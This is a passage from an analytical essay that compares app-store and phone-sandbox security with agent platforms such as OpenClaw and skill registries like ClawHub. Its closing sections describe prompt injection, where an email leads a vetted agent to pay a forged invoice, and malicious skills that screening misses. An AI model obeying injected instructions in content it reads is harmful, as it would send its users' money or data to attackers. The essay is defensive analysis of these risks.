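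Removing a bad app from a store doesn't necessarily keep it off people's phones either. In the 2019 data, almost 5% of unwanted installations came from restoring a backup or copying apps to a new phone. Some developers also spread their apps across several store accounts, so that when a store closes one, the apps in the others stay available.

App review also does little about practices that a store tolerates. *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021), by Kollnig and colleagues, compared 24,000 Android and iPhone apps from 2020 and found that neither system was clearly better for privacy. Apps on both systems tracked people without consent and sent personal data to countries with weaker legal protection. Among children's apps, the iPhone versions tended to contain less advertising-related tracking but could more often get the child's location. These apps had all passed a store's checks.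 The researchers blame part of the lack of transparency on design decisions by Apple and Google. The comparison may have changed since Apple introduced a rule in 2021 that apps must ask before tracking people across other companies' apps.

### Apple's notarisation and Google's identity checks

Both companies have recently moved toward the middle. Apple has opened the iPhone a little, and Google is tightening its control over Android.

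European Union law forced Apple to let iPhone users in the EU install other app stores from 2024. Apple still examines every app first, in a process called notarisation. It checks that the app works as described and contains no known malware, and mostly leaves questions of taste and business to the other store. This keeps a basic safety check without giving one store a monopoly. The objection is that Apple has its own store to protect but still decides what its rivals may offer, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it refused an app for safety or for commercial advantage.

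Google's developer verification checks developers instead of apps. Frey compares it to an airport ID check, which confirms who a traveller is but doesn't inspect the luggage. Developers must prove their identity and register their apps, including those they distribute outside Play. This is meant to stop people from returning under a new name each time Google removes one of their apps.

Some of the 2019 data supports this approach. Every Android app carries the digital signature of whoever built it. Kotzias and colleagues found that 86% of these signers had produced no unwanted files, and another 13% had produced only unwanted files. Very few had produced both, so knowing who made an app is a good clue to whether it is safe. Many of the signers may have made only one or two files, which would exaggerate the pattern. A banned developer can also create a new signature for free, but would find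 it much harder to replace a government identity document.

Identity checks haven't kept bad developers out of Google Play, though. Google has required verification there since 2023, but it says it still banned more than 80,000 accounts in 2025 that had tried to publish harmful apps. It also blocked 1.75 million apps that broke its rules, though not all of them were necessarily malicious. Criminals can use a stolen identity or pay somebody else to register. Verification probably makes each new attempt slower and more expensive, but Google hasn't published figures showing by how much.

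The new rules took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that they will start to apply worldwide in January 2027, first in seven large stores and then everywhere else over several months. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations.

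People can still install an unregistered app, but Google has deliberately made it inconvenient (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). They can connect the phone to a computer and use a developer's tool, or go through what Google calls the "advanced flow", which includes a 24-hour wait (Bonggolto, 2026, *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*). The wait makes sense as a defence against fraud. A scammer who poses as the bank and tells a frightened customer to install a "security app" needs the customer to act immediately. By the next day, the customer may have talked to a relative or the real bank.

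Critics object mainly to how much power this gives Google. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the scheme, says developers must pay a fee, provide a government identity document, agree to Google's terms, provide proof of their private signing key and list all their apps. Volunteers who write free apps may not want to give a large company any of this, and developers under repressive governments may have good reason to stay anonymous. Holwerda fears the end of F-Droid, whose apps come from many independent developers, and gives the example of a version of Firefox that isn't available through any channel Google approves.

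The campaign also says that there is "no opt-out", but the advanced flow is one. Google has made other concessions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices, raised from an original limit of 20, without paying or showing an identity document. Google had planned to cover every app in the first four countries from September, but it limited the first stage to participating stores.

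Google made the concessions voluntarily and could withdraw them, so they don't permanently limit its power. It could also refuse to verify a developer for reasons unrelated to malware. A manufacturer can still build a phone from Android's public code without any of these checks, but the phone wouldn't be certified and couldn't include Google Play. Google's control over Android therefore comes from the closed services around the code. Similarly, Anthropic could raise the price of running OpenClaw on Claude without changing OpenClaw's code.

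### What carries over to agents

The evidence on phone updates applies fairly well to agent platforms. Android phones fell behind because several companies had to act before a fix reached the customer, and some of them had little reason to hurry. OpenClaw's own update chain is short, although many self-hosted copies still go unpatched. But Microsoft, Tencent and others now build products on OpenClaw, and each product needs its own updates. Like people who bought a Samsung phone in 2013, their customers have to wait for another company to adapt a fix that is already public.

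Customers of those products could ask for the kind of information that Thomas and colleagues assembled for phones. They can learn little from an advisory count about how quickly a company passes on OpenClaw's fixes. They would learn more from f, the share of the time that customers' agents had no known critical flaws. A vendor that hosts its agents could calculate f from its own records. For copies on users' own machines, somebody would need a research app like Device Analyzer and thousands of volunteers.

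The app store figures are also a reason for caution about skill registries such as ClawHub. If most people get their skills from one registry, most malicious installations may come from it too, even if it screens skills better than its competitors. That wouldn't be a reason to use one with weaker screening. Two registries that are both open to strangers can also differ as much as Amazon's store and Bazaar did, so a company choosing one should give more weight to its screening than to its name.

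Google's identity checks would be harder to copy. They work because a service on the phone examines each new app and the owner can't remove that service. On a home computer that runs OpenClaw, the owner can delete any check in the program or paste a skill's instructions straight into the agent. A registry could still verify its publishers, which would help users who want the protection and slow attackers who upload hundreds of skills from a few accounts. A waiting period would need no identity documents. If an agent held back every newly published skill for a day, scanners and other users would have some time to discover a malicious one.

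Phones and agents differ most in what happens after installation. Android and the iPhone run each app in its own sandbox by default. A game can't read another app's messages, and it has to ask before it uses the camera or the user's location. Thomas and colleagues considered the sandbox the best place to stop an attack, better than the store or the moment of installation, because it can also contain an app that changes after review or that an attacker takes over. When app review misses malware, the sandbox still limits what most of it can do. Many agents have no sandbox by default, so malware that a skill registry misses can do more harm.

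Prompt injection has no equivalent in ordinary apps. A banking app pays the account its user enters, and no wording in an email will change that. An agent can pass every review, come from a verified developer and have no malicious skills, and still pay a forged invoice. App review was designed to find bad software, but this attack works without changing the software that reviewers approved.

Developers could give each skill its own permissions, as phones do for apps, so that a skill for reading invoices couldn't open the password store. This is hard because a skill is mostly text in a shared prompt, and the harness can't reliably tell which piece of text led the model to ask for a file. Running each skill in a separate agent with its own limited access would help, but it would take more computing and more work to set up.

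Phone companies could confine apps strictly because most apps need little beyond their own data, but an agent that pays invoices needs access to both the mailbox and the bank account.
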